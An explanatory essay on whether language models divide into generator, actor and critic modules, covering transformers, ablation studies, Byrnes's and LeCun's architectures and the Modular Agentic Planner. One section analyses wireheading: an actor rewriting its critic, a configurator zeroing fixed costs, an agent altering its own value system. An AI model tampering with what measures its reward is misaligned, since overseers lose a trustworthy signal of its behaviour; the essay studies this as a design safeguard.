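# Can a large language model be divided into specialised modules, and what is lost when one network does every job?

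## The three roles, and what counts as a module

A system is modular when each of its parts does a particular job and can be changed or removed without much harm to what the others do. Engineers build most machines this way, and neuroscientists have argued for well over a century about how modular the brain is. In artificial intelligence, many designs for agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions, have separate parts for thinking up options, choosing among them and judging how good they are. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no such division in its design. The same network can propose a course of action, judge it and then carry it out.

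Such a network may still have specialised parts, since training can produce structure that nobody designed. Whether it does, and whether it loses anything if it doesn't, depend on what counts as a part. People use the word "modular" for several different things.

### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In practice, the network works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model produces a plan, a verdict on a plan and a command to a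 web browser in the same way, one token at a time.

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The original 2017 design used 512 numbers per vector, and large models now use several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a range of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block has two main components, attention and a feed-forward layer.

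Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the word "it" could turn out to mean the chicken or the road, so the vector for "it" needs something from both. An attention head, the unit that does this work, computes for the token at position i a weighted sum over that token and all earlier ones:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

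Here vⱼ is a vector that the head derives from token j, and αᵢⱼ is the weight that token j gets. The head finds the weight by multiplying two other vectors of d numbers each, a "query" qᵢ from the current token and a "key" kⱼ from token j. The better the two match, the larger the weight. The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. A block runs several heads in parallel and combines their outputs.

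The feed-forward layer treats each token's vector on its own:

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward layer multiplies the vector x by a table of weights W₁, adds the constants b₁, and sets every negative result to zero (ReLU). It then uses W₂ and b₂ to return the list to its original length. Researchers usually call the numbers between these two steps, 2,048 per layer in the original transformer, the language model's neurons. The values they take on a given text are their activations.

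Every attention head and feed-forward layer takes its input from the same running vector, which engineers call the residual stream, and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the network converts this total into probabilities for the next token. Because all the components share one stream, the architecture does not divide them into separate modules, and any specialisation among neurons comes from training.

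Training means setting the weights, the numbers in tables such as W₁. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens. In the first stage, pretraining, the network computes probabilities for the next token of some real text, and the training program shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Jurafsky and Martin list three later stages, including instruction tuning and preference alignment. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on examples of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has preferred one, and makes the preferred response more likely.

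The last stage is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. The model attempts problems that have a clear right answer, such as mathematics problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more likely. Pretraining supplies a correct answer at every token, whereas reinforcement learning may supply only a score for a whole attempt, without identifying which of its thousands of tokens deserved the credit.

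### Generator, actor and critic

Someone leaves work at six and wonders what to do with the evening. They think of going to the gym and imagine a crowded changing room, tired legs and better sleep. Then they think of going to the café and imagine the noise and the cake. The gym seems worth about a five out of ten and the café a seven, so they walk to the café.

The generator produces candidate thoughts and predicts what would follow from each. The critic estimates how good each candidate is (here, the five and the seven). The actor chooses one and carries it out. The definitions don't require a separate component for each role.

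Authors divide the three roles differently. One model of decision-making in the human brain combines the generator and the actor. In this model, a thought that is rated highly enough stays in place and starts to control the muscles, with no further step of choosing. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an agent that splits the generator's job in two, with the actor proposing actions and a separate world model predicting their results. The simplest "actor-critic" programs in reinforcement learning have essentially no generator. The actor chooses an action directly from the situation, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. So two authors who both write that their system has a separate actor may not have separated the same thing.

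### Calls, weights and signals

The question "is it modular?" runs together at least three others.

The roles can be separated in three ways. They can run in separate calls, where a call is a single run of a model from a prompt to a finished reply. A system can use one call to propose and another to judge, or do both in one long reply. The roles can also have separate weights, or two or more of them can share the same weights. Finally, the roles can learn from separate signals, where a signal is whatever the changes to the weights are supposed to improve.

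Suppose the person with the free evening asks a chatbot for a plan, then pastes it into a new conversation with the same chatbot and asks for a mark out of ten. The calls are separate, and the second starts without the reasoning that led to the plan, which may help because it has no earlier argument to continue. But both calls use the same weights. If training has left the network with the wrong closing time for the café, it can use that time in the plan and then miss the error when marking it. Sending the plan to another company's model would make the weights separate too, but even that might not catch the error if both networks learned the closing time from the same out-of-date web page.

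The actor and the critic should have separate signals because they have different jobs. Suppose the café turns out to be dull, a three where the critic had predicted a seven. The critic should lower its estimate to be more accurate, and the actor, whose job is to bring about good evenings, should become less likely to choose the café. If the critic's weights also changed to produce higher marks, it could reach a perfect result by giving everything a ten, which would make it useless to the actor.

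Separate weights do not guarantee separate training signals, either. Meta AI explains that in LeCun's design, the gradient of a single cost (how to change each number so that the cost falls) can pass back through all the other modules, even though they are distinct. Shared weights tie the roles together more closely, since any change that improves the proposals may also make the judging better or worse.

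### Roles and domains

A role is a job in the decision loop. A domain is a kind of subject matter, such as language, arithmetic or social reasoning. Each role can draw on several domains, and roles can share them. The generator may need social knowledge (a friend might be there) and a little arithmetic (the café closes in two hours) to propose the café, and the critic needs both to judge the proposal.

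Much of the recent evidence for modules inside language models concerns domains. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for separate sets of neurons behind language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. They sorted their 46 tasks by subject matter, not by role. A network could use the same distinct set of arithmetic neurons both to produce a sum and to check one, which would make it modular by domain but leave it without a separate critic. An engineer could also add a second network as a critic, and the domains inside that network may be completely mixed together. Evidence for one kind of module is therefore not evidence for the other, although it is easy to conclude that language models have something like a critic because they have modules.

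### Testing for a module

A part is a module if changing or removing it has a large effect on one function and little effect on others. Modularity is therefore a matter of degree. Researchers can test for it by damaging a part and seeing which abilities suffer.

In a language model, experimenters do the damage by ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network's activity while it runs. They can set the chosen neurons to zero or hold them at their average value. Han and colleagues mainly swapped in activations from a similar problem. For example, while the network worked on 86 + 15, they gave the chosen neurons the activations those neurons had on 86 + 16. If the neurons matter for the sum, the answer should tend to go wrong. Swapping has the advantage of using values that the network actually produces, whereas zeros may put it into a state that never occurs in normal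 use.

Recording which neurons are active during a task is much easier, and many studies have done only that. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call this kind of selectivity a proxy. A neuron can respond strongly to arithmetic and contribute nothing to the answer. Their gold standard is the double dissociation, which neuroscientists have long used to study brain injuries. In a double dissociation, damage to part A impairs function 1 and spares function 2, while damage to part B does the reverse.

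The figures in this table are invented. They describe an imaginary network that has to find workable plans and also classify other people's plans as workable or not.

| | Finds a plan that works | Judges a plan correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 82% | 88% |
| Without part A | 31% | 85% |
| Without part B | 79% | 54% |

Without part A, the network scores 51 points lower on finding plans and 3 points lower on judging them. Without part B, it scores 3 points lower on finding plans and 34 points lower on judging them, which leaves its judging accuracy at 54%. If half of the plans work, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so almost none of the critic's ability is left. This pattern is a double dissociation between finding plans and judging them.

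The row for part A alone could have a simpler explanation. Finding a plan may be harder than judging one, so any damage of that size would affect finding first. That explanation would be likelier if the network without part B had scored 35% on finding plans and 84% on judging them. The row for part B rules it out, because removing that part severely damages judging, the supposedly easier task, while leaving finding largely intact.

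An experimenter who looked only at the agent's final choice would see it get worse whether the proposer or the critic was damaged, because a good decision needs both a decent option and a decent judgement of it. To test the two roles separately, she has to score the proposals before the critic filters them, and score the critic on plans from another source.

Real networks rarely produce such a clean table. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares damaged models with people who have aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury or disease. The study isolates circuits for distinct language functions but finds that the resulting patterns of impairment are heavily entangled. Language models also contain a good deal of redundancy, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the ablated part was unused. Another part may have done the same work.

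A network with built-in compartments can seem more specialised than it is. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) points out that when damage to one expert has only local effects, this may be partly due to the routing rather than a real division of labour.

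Whether a network counts as modular also depends on what the experimenter removes. Suppose two neurons have activations 5 and 3. One function uses their sum, 8, and another uses their difference, 2. Setting the first neuron to zero gives a sum of 3 and a difference of −3, which disrupts both functions, and so does setting the second to zero. But changing the pair to 1 and −1 removes the sum and leaves the difference at 2, so the two functions can be separated, though not by removing single neurons. Saha and colleagues argue that researchers have often declared a network non-modular after showing only that its single neurons were not specialised. The natural unit may be a subspace, a set of directions in a layer's activity, each of which may be spread over many neurons.

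Two functions can show a perfect double dissociation without being independent of each other. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) makes this point about people, in whom damage can separate vision from language even though language shapes how they see. Likewise, a critic could be cleanly separated from a generator even if it had acquired most of its knowledge from the generator's predictions.

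## Two designs that keep the critic separate: Byrnes's model of the brain and LeCun's agent

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI with brain-like algorithms safe, proposed the model of the brain in which a highly rated thought takes control of the muscles. In his model, some parts of the brain produce thoughts and others judge them. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a similar division for an artificial agent. Both explain in some detail what each part has to learn and what it learns from, though neither was describing a language model.

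Byrnes presents his model as his current view, not as the consensus among neuroscientists, which he doubts ever exists. He has revised it several times, and in 2024 he deleted some of the neuroanatomy after deciding it was mostly wrong. The model is therefore better read as a detailed hypothesis than as evidence that the brain is modular in this way.

### How a thought wins or loses in Byrnes's model

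Byrnes first divides the brain into two subsystems, both of which are involved in every decision. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum, learns from scratch during a person's life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs reactions that the genes have mostly fixed in advance.

The Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex, first produces a thought, such as a plan, a memory or an idea about what one is looking at. The senses and knowledge of the world rule some thoughts out. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar, but she can't normally think that she is doing it. The Thought Generator selects one of the many thoughts that remain possible, so it serves as both a world model and an actor.

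The Thought Assessors then score the thought. Byrnes supposes that there are hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting a different signal from the Steering Subsystem. If the thought is "I'm going to eat candy right now", one assessor predicts a sweet taste. Others might predict goosebumps or a release of the stress hormone cortisol. An assessor in the striatum estimates the thought's valence, which is how good or bad it is overall. This assessor is the part most like the critic in reinforcement learning.

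Byrnes calls the full set of predictions a scorecard. The brain needs something like it because a thought is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex, and the pattern for candy depends on what each person has learned. Genes therefore can't contain instructions for reading that pattern, but they can specify how to respond to a signal that means "sweet taste coming".

The Steering Subsystem sets the actual valence by combining the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on. It can use the assessor's guess or override it, and Byrnes suspects that it often does something in between. Suppose an animal that has learned to dislike very salty water becomes short of salt. The assessor still guesses a low valence for the thought of drinking the water, but another assessor predicts the taste of salt. The Steering Subsystem detects the shortage and gives the thought a high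 valence anyway.

A thought with high valence grows stronger and takes control, while one with low valence disappears and the Thought Generator produces another. The person with the free evening has to consider the gym and the café one after the other, because both thoughts use the same pools of neurons and would interfere with each other. Byrnes thinks all vertebrates compare options like this. A fish on the way to its cave might briefly think of going to the reef instead, drop the idea because it scores worse, and swim on.

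The parts learn from different signals. The Thought Generator builds its world model by learning to predict the next sensory input, and it learns by reinforcement to produce thoughts with high valence. Each Thought Assessor learns to predict its own signal by comparing its prediction with the value the Steering Subsystem supplies shortly afterwards. The Steering Subsystem itself was shaped by evolution, not learning. Byrnes describes the valence assessor's learning as closely related to temporal difference learning, in which each prediction moves towards the next one. The critic can therefore learn even while the Steering Subsystem is accepting its predictions. When the Steering Subsystem overrides a prediction, for example because the food arrives or the burn starts to hurt, the critic receives new information and gradually learns to anticipate it earlier.

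### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides his agent into six modules.

| Module | Job | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Mostly by learning representations that help to predict later observations |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions | By predicting later observations |
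| Cost | Scores each state for discomfort | The intrinsic cost never changes; the critic learns to predict it |
| Actor | Searches for a good series of actions and carries out the first | Searches afresh each time, and can learn to copy the results |
| Short-term memory | Keeps states and their costs | Adds new records as the agent acts |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules for the task | LeCun leaves this open |

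The cost of a state s is the sum of an intrinsic cost and a trainable cost, which is the critic:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) and TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

For a robot, the intrinsic terms ICᵢ might measure overheating and a low battery. They might also include a drive to stand up, curiosity, or displeasure at human pain. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ, so it can focus the robot on different goals at different times.

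To make a decision, the actor proposes a series of actions, and the world model predicts the states they would lead to, one step at a time. The cost module adds up C(s) over those states. Because all the modules are differentiable, the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total, and adjust the actions to reduce it. After several rounds of adjustment, it carries out the first action, then repeats the process from the new state. If the actions are separate choices, such as left or right, the actor can use a tree search instead of making small adjustments.

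Suppose a robot with a low battery can wait or cross a hot floor to its charger. The world model predicts discomforts of 3, 4 and 5 over the next three steps if it waits, and 6, 1 and 0 if it crosses. Crossing has the lower total, 7 against 12. If the world model predicted only one step ahead, waiting would seem better, at 3 against 6. But a critic that had learned how much discomfort usually follows could add 9 for waiting and 1 for crossing, which gives the same totals without simulating the last two steps. LeCun gives the critic two purposes, which are to estimate later discomfort in this way and to let the agent work towards subgoals.

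When Meta AI previewed the design in February 2022, it listed the training of the critic among the details still to settle. LeCun's paper of that June gives a simple method. The critic takes a state from memory, together with the intrinsic cost at some later time, and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error:

‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

A critic like the robot's would have to predict a sum of later costs instead of a single one, which LeCun also allows for. The intrinsic cost must never change, either through learning or outside interference, because he thinks the agent could otherwise drift into bad behaviour. The critic can change with experience, and *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) interprets these changes as the influence of culture, norms and other people.

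Both designs have a fixed source of value and a learned critic that anticipates it. They differ on some of the anatomy (LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes puts in the half of the brain that learns), but a bigger difference is how the fixed part gets its information. LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the state of the world from perception or from the world model. Those modules learn their own representations, and a formula written in advance has no obvious way to find "human in pain" among the numbers. In Byrnes's model, the scorecard translates what has been learned into a form the fixed part can use, but LeCun's design has no clear equivalent. A commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay about the design, raises the same problem, asking how anyone could reliably point to something in a world model that keeps changing.

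LeCun's agent can also act without consulting the cost module. Planning is slow, and the agent has only one world model, so it can plan for only one complex task at a time. After it finds good actions by searching, it can train a policy, a network that maps the state directly to an action, to reproduce them. The policy then handles familiar situations on its own. It contains no critic, although a critic helped choose the actions it learned to copy.

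LeCun's recent work has concentrated on the world model. In 2026, he published LeWorldModel with Lucas Maes, Quentin Le Lidec, Damien Scieur and Randall Balestriero. It learns from pixels to predict abstract representations of what comes next, the kind of prediction his 2022 paper recommends. The version in *Traj-LeWM* (2026), called LeWM, has an image encoder and a predictor, with about 18 million weights in total.

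*Traj-LeWM* adds something closer to a critic. The baseline planner scores a series of actions only by where it ends up. The new part, a network with 824,833 weights (about 4% of the enlarged model), also scores the route, using the state at each step, the change to the next state, the remaining difference from the goal and the time elapsed. The network is learned, but it doesn't predict a fixed intrinsic cost, and the system has nothing like LeCun's configurator. These systems therefore test only part of his architecture.

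### Why an actor should not train its own critic

A commenter on Byrnes's model asked why the brain would need two learned parts when the Thought Generator already gets feedback from the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes gave an evolutionary answer. An animal needs to estimate how much a course of action would help it pass on its genes, and it needs to find courses of action that score well on that estimate. Learning would improve both abilities, but they conflict, as in the example of the dull café. If the actor's learning rule could also change the critic's weights, it would immediately set every score to the maximum. Byrnes calls this wireheading, which means getting a reward by tampering with whatever measures it. He concludes that the actor and the critic need separate training signals and update rules.

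I​t helps to write the two rules down. Let V be the critic's score for a plan and G the plan's actual value. The critic's rule reduces (V − G)², and the actor's rule increases V. If only the actor's rule changes the critic, V rises without limit, as Byrnes says. But an engineer might add the rules together and minimise

(V − G)² − βV

where β sets how much the actor's goal counts. The minimum is at V = G + β/2. With β = 2, a plan worth 5 gets a score of 6, which is wrong but hardly a catastrophe.

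That result assumes that the agent tries each plan as often as it imagines it. If it imagines a plan k times for every time it tries it, and the critic can score each plan separately, the score settles at G + kβ/2. A plan worth 5 that the agent imagines fifty times per trial scores 55, and the score of a plan it never tries rises without limit. The agent would therefore keep choosing whatever it had tested least. Byrnes's claim that every score goes to the maximum is too strong for a blend of the two rules. But his case for keeping the rules apart still holds, because planning consists largely of imagining things one hasn't tried.

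It doesn't follow that the actor and the critic must be separate networks. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses an arrangement that is common in reinforcement learning. Its actor and critic have their own weights, but both work from the same world model. The actor imagines a series of events in the world model, and the critic learns to predict the return, a total of the rewards that follow. In its standard form, the return is

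Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁]

Here r is the reward, v is the critic's estimate, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The study sets λ to 0.95, so the return depends mostly on the imagined rewards and only a little on the critic's next estimate.

The program treats this return as a fixed number when it updates the critic. When it updates the actor, it also treats the difference between the return and the critic's estimate as fixed. The actor's update makes actions that did better than estimated more likely, and the actor can't improve its result by raising the critic's estimate. Neither update changes the world model.

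The same precaution would work if the actor and critic were two output layers on one network. The actor's updates would alter the shared layers, which could make the critic less accurate but wouldn't push its scores systematically upwards. Byrnes's argument therefore requires separate signals, and separate weights are one way to enforce them. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* doesn't measure how much the separate weights help, because this part of the system is the same in all the methods it compares.

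It also makes sense for the two parts to share most of their knowledge, because a critic that had to learn about the world from rewards alone would learn slowly. In his slides *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022), LeCun estimates that reinforcement learning supplies a few bits of information for some samples, while predicting video supplies millions of bits per sample. Prediction can supply the knowledge and a small critic can use it, as Byrnes's Thought Assessors do when they guess from activity in the cortex.

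LeCun's design is less protected than it looks. During planning, the gradient of the cost passes through the critic and the world model but changes only the proposed actions, which is harmless. However, LeCun also allows the gradient to be used for learning. If it trained the world model, the model could learn to predict low-cost futures whatever the agent did. The configurator could also be a problem, because it sets the weights on the intrinsic costs. If it learned to reduce the total cost, it could set them all to zero, and the intrinsic cost, which is meant to be immutable, would have no effect.

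*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* raises a related worry that training the whole system together could teach the world model or the configurator to choose actions in its own way. LeCun's diagram would then no longer accurately show what each module does. One commenter was moderately optimistic that a world model could remain just a world model, because designers can tailor its data structure and learning algorithm to that job.

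Even a completely separate critic can be vulnerable to a capable actor. Byrnes gives the example of a person who thinks of having surgery to alter their own Steering Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem doesn't understand what it is or what the surgery would do, so it may rate the idea highly. The Modular Agentic Planner, by contrast, prompts one language model to play every role, but no training is going on, so the actor can't rewrite its critic that way.

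### Is a language model a generator without a critic?

Another commenter on Byrnes's model suggested that language models might be like a Thought Generator without Thought Assessors, because they were good at producing sentences but seemed bad at judging their quality. The commenter called this idea extremely speculative. Someone replied in the same thread that if judging is the harder task, training might produce a good generator first.

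Byrnes doubted that a language model is like a brain without its Thought Assessors and Steering Subsystem. The people who wrote the training text had both, so a model that learns to reproduce their text is presumably learning to imitate the output of the whole system. He imagined replacing both parts in a person with a constant signal that the current thought is good. He expected that person to talk without any inhibitions, rather like someone in a manic episode, and language models don't write like that.

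The other side had a good answer to this last point. A language model with no critic would be as likely to imitate a very careful writer as a reckless one, so a cautious style is weak evidence of a critic. A lack of judgement might instead show up as text that sounds reasonable until it eventually goes badly wrong.

Neither side proposed an experiment, but their readings lead to different expectations.

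| Test | If it is only a generator | If it imitates the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Judging someone else's plan | Little better than guessing | Roughly as good as the judgements people write down |
| Continuing an argument that contains a mistake | Carries on from the mistake | Sometimes notices and corrects it, as writers do |
| Adding a separate critic | Helps almost everywhere | Helps mainly where human text is a poor guide |
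| Ablation | No part matters mainly for judging | Could go either way |

Only the last row is relevant to modularity. Byrnes's reply is about a language model's output, and a network could imitate a system with a separate critic while doing everything in one set of weights with no separate modules. LeCun's policy is a simple example, since it reproduces the results of planning without containing the modules that did the planning.

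Imitation also has a limit that neither side mentioned. People drop most of their bad thoughts before writing anything and delete many of the bad sentences they do write, so published text contains relatively few thoughts that the critic rejected. A model trained on it could become very good at producing the kind of text people keep and still be poor at recognising mistakes that a human writer would have removed, including its own.

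According to LeCun, a machine that watches an expert can learn a policy that reproduces what the expert does, or it can infer what the expert was trying to achieve and use that as a critic. In pretraining, a language model is trained only to do the first. But to predict the next token well, it may have to work out what the writer was trying to achieve. If so, it would have some of the knowledge a critic needs, whether or not it stores that knowledge separately.

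## One model prompted to play every role: the Modular Agentic Planner

A language model can have some of the knowledge a critic needs and still not use it while planning. In 2023, Ida Momennejad of Microsoft Research and her colleagues described buildings to language models and asked for routes through them. The routes often went between rooms with no connecting door. But the models could recognise that such a step was impossible when asked about it on its own.

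Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, responded by using separate calls for proposing and checking. *Nature Communications* published the work in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. Their system, the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), has six modules. In the main experiments, every module runs as separate calls to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so all six share the same weights. Each module's prompt describes one job and usually includes two or three worked examples.

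| Module | Job | Closest role |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets a subgoal on the way to the goal | Generator |
| Actor | Proposes possible actions | Generator |
| Monitor | Checks each action against the rules and explains any violation | Critic |
| Predictor | Works out the state that would follow from an action | Generator |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps remain from that state | Critic |
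| Orchestrator | Decides whether the plan has reached the subgoal or goal | Critic |

The Actor module only proposes moves, which makes it a generator in the sense used here. An ordinary program compares the Evaluator's estimates and chooses the move with the best one.

### How MAP chooses one move

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a stack and never onto a smaller disk, until the whole stack is on another peg. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

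Mondal and colleagues disguised the puzzle so that GPT-4 couldn't easily rely on descriptions of the puzzle in its training data. Three lists, A, B and C, replace the pegs, and numbers replace the disks, with 0 standing for the largest disk. The player can move only the last number in a list, and can add it to the end of another list only if it is larger than every number already there.

Suppose A = [0, 1, 2], the other lists are empty, and all three numbers have to end up in C. The 0 must reach C first, so 1 and 2 have to move out of the way. The TaskDecomposer sets the subgoal A = [0], B = [1, 2], C = [].

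The Actor has to propose two moves, say 2 to C and 1 to B. The Monitor goes through the rules, finds that 1 isn't the last number in A, and sends that explanation back to the Actor. The Actor tries again with 2 to B, which is legal. This exchange can go on for up to ten rounds.

The Predictor then writes out the lists as they would stand after each move, and the same process runs again from both positions, so that MAP looks two moves ahead. It now has up to four possible futures, including these two:

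| Next two moves | Resulting lists | Moves still needed for the subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to C, then 1 to B | A = [0], B = [1], C = [2] | 1 |
| 2 to B, then 1 to C | A = [0], B = [2], C = [1] | 3 |

With an accurate Evaluator, the program would choose to move 2 to C. It would add that one move to the plan, search again from the new position, and repeat these steps until the Orchestrator detected that the lists matched the subgoal. MAP would then plan for the final goal in the same way.

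The Evaluator can be inaccurate, however, as this move shows. Mondal and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to generate the scoring rule, which adds up the differences between each number's present and target places in a list, plus a penalty for each number that has to change lists. In the top row of the table, 2 has to change lists and move up a place. In the bottom row, 2 has to move up a place and 1 has to change lists. Both rows score 1 plus the penalty, so if GPT-4 applies the rule exactly, the two futures tie and the program picks a move at random. GPT-4's output also included the claim that the rule never overestimates the distance, but it does so in the top row, where only one move remains.

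### Results with GPT-4

The main comparison used 24 three-disk problems with different starting positions. A problem counted as solved only if the plan contained no invalid moves. The researchers compared MAP with five simpler ways of using GPT-4. In three of them, the prompt gave GPT-4 no examples (zero-shot), two solved examples, or examples that spelled out the reasoning (chain of thought). The other two were multi-agent debate, in which several copies with the same job discuss their answers, and tree of thought, which searches through branching plans but uses fewer, broader roles than MAP.

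| Method | Three disks: solved | Three disks: invalid moves | Four disks: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 11% | 30% | 2% |
| Two solved examples | 46% | 12% | 1% |
| Chain of thought | 42% | 22% | 5% |
| Multi-agent debate | 25% | 24% | 1% |
| Tree of thought | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| MAP | 74% | 0% | 24% |

On Tower of Hanoi problems with three disks, MAP solved nearly seven times as many as zero-shot GPT-4. It did much worse with four disks, which none of its examples covered, solving 24% of the problems. That figure comes from a single run because more runs would have cost too much. MAP made no invalid moves on the four-disk problems, so following the rules wasn't enough to solve them.

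In Valuepath, a task that involves navigating a building, the model had to find the shortest route to the larger of two rewards without passing the smaller one. MAP solved all 13 problems, against 54% for zero-shot GPT-4 and 91% for GPT-4 with examples. When the researchers changed the rewards partway through, MAP solved 48% and GPT-4 with examples solved 54%. They report that MAP proposed no invalid moves in any of the building tasks, although their table shows 1% invalid moves for a version with a locked door.

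MAP also helped a smaller model. With Meta's Llama3-70B in every module, MAP solved 50% of the three-disk problems. The best result for Llama3-70B without MAP was 29%.

The researchers then removed one component at a time. MAP solved 50% of the three-disk problems without the TaskDecomposer and 32% without tree search, still making no invalid moves in either case. Without the Monitor, it solved 27%, and 31% of its moves were invalid, about the same as for zero-shot GPT-4. These ablations show that MAP is modular, but they remove calls from a program without disabling any part of the network, so GPT-4 could be doing all six jobs with the same neurons.

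Mondal and colleagues examined the logs of one run in which MAP failed on six problems, and found no mistakes by the Monitor, Predictor or Orchestrator. The Actor and the Evaluator each made at least one mistake in every failure, such as failing to propose or choose a move that got closer to the subgoal. The same model was therefore reliable at checking whether a move was legal but not at judging whether it was useful. Checking a rule takes a few fixed steps, whereas judging progress requires looking ahead. These results complicate the suggestion that a language model can generate answers but not evaluate them.

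### Separate calls, more computation or better prompts?

MAP averaged 149 calls and about 109,000 input tokens per three-disk problem, while GPT-4 with two examples used one call and 811 input tokens. MAP may have done better because it used so much more computation.

The amount of computation can't fully explain MAP's results. A version of MAP that stored and reused answers solved 77% of problems with 42 calls per problem, while tree of thought solved 6% with 46. Searching three moves ahead instead of two raised the number of calls by about half but didn't improve the results. Debate also used several copies of GPT-4, but it did worse than a single call with examples.

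However, the extra calls might have worked well in a simpler method, which is to ask GPT-4 with examples for several different plans and have the Monitor and Orchestrator discard any that break a rule or miss the goal. GPT-4 with examples solved 46% of problems in one attempt, so if attempts were independent, two would solve 71% and three would solve 84%. They wouldn't be fully independent, because some starting positions are harder than others. The study didn't test this method, which would still need a critic in a separate call but might not need the other modules.

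The prompts are a more serious rival explanation. The TaskDecomposer's prompt contains a strategy for this particular puzzle, one that psychologists sometimes give to human participants. When the researchers gave the same strategy to the simpler methods, zero-shot GPT-4 rose from 11% to 23% and chain of thought from 42% to 50%, while GPT-4 with two examples stayed at 46%. All stayed well below MAP's 74%. But MAP without the TaskDecomposer, and so without the strategy, solved 50%, only four points more than GPT-4 with two examples, or about one problem out of 24.

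Tailored examples also mattered on PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems. Its Mystery Blocksworld section replaces the names of blocks and actions with misleading ones. MAP solved 27.4% of these problems with its examples and 8.2% without them. GPT-4 on its own solved 7.8% with examples.

Good prompts weren't enough either. When Mondal and colleagues ran tree of thought with prompts taken from MAP, its invalid moves fell from 14% to 4%, but it still solved only 6% of the three-disk problems. Tree of thought combines the jobs of the Actor and Predictor in one module and those of the Monitor and Evaluator in another, so this result suggests that keeping the jobs separate helps. It isn't a clean test, because tree of thought also has no equivalent of the TaskDecomposer or the Orchestrator.

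The Monitor provides the best evidence that separate calls can help when the weights are shared. Without it, nearly a third of the moves were invalid, and a second call to the same network was enough to catch them. GPT-4 evidently could apply the rules but often failed to do so while proposing moves. It is unclear whether the check had to be in a separate call. The Monitor's prompt gives exact instructions for applying each rule, and none of the simpler methods had GPT-4 propose a move, check it using such instructions and revise it in one reply.

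### Reasoning models and the dispute over Tower of Hanoi

Newer reasoning models do something like this by themselves. They write out a long chain of working before they answer, often trying an idea and correcting it, because their training rewarded chains that led to right answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested several of these models on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles without a scaffold (a surrounding program of the kind MAP provides).

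The reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, which takes at least 31 moves, while MAP's three-disk problems took at most seven. The comparison is a little unfair to MAP, since Apple used the familiar version with pegs and disks, but the improvement is clear. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to about zero on larger puzzles. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

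Apple's title suggested that the reasoning was an illusion, and objections came quickly. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, and a model sometimes stopped partway through a long list and wrote that this was to avoid making the answer too long. Another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution at the larger sizes, so Apple had marked models as failing when they didn't solve an impossible problem. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They produced one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he acknowledged that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

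In a later version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution and pointed out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs of people, even though three pairs need only 11 moves. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and an illegal move at that point can't be explained by the model stopping to save space.

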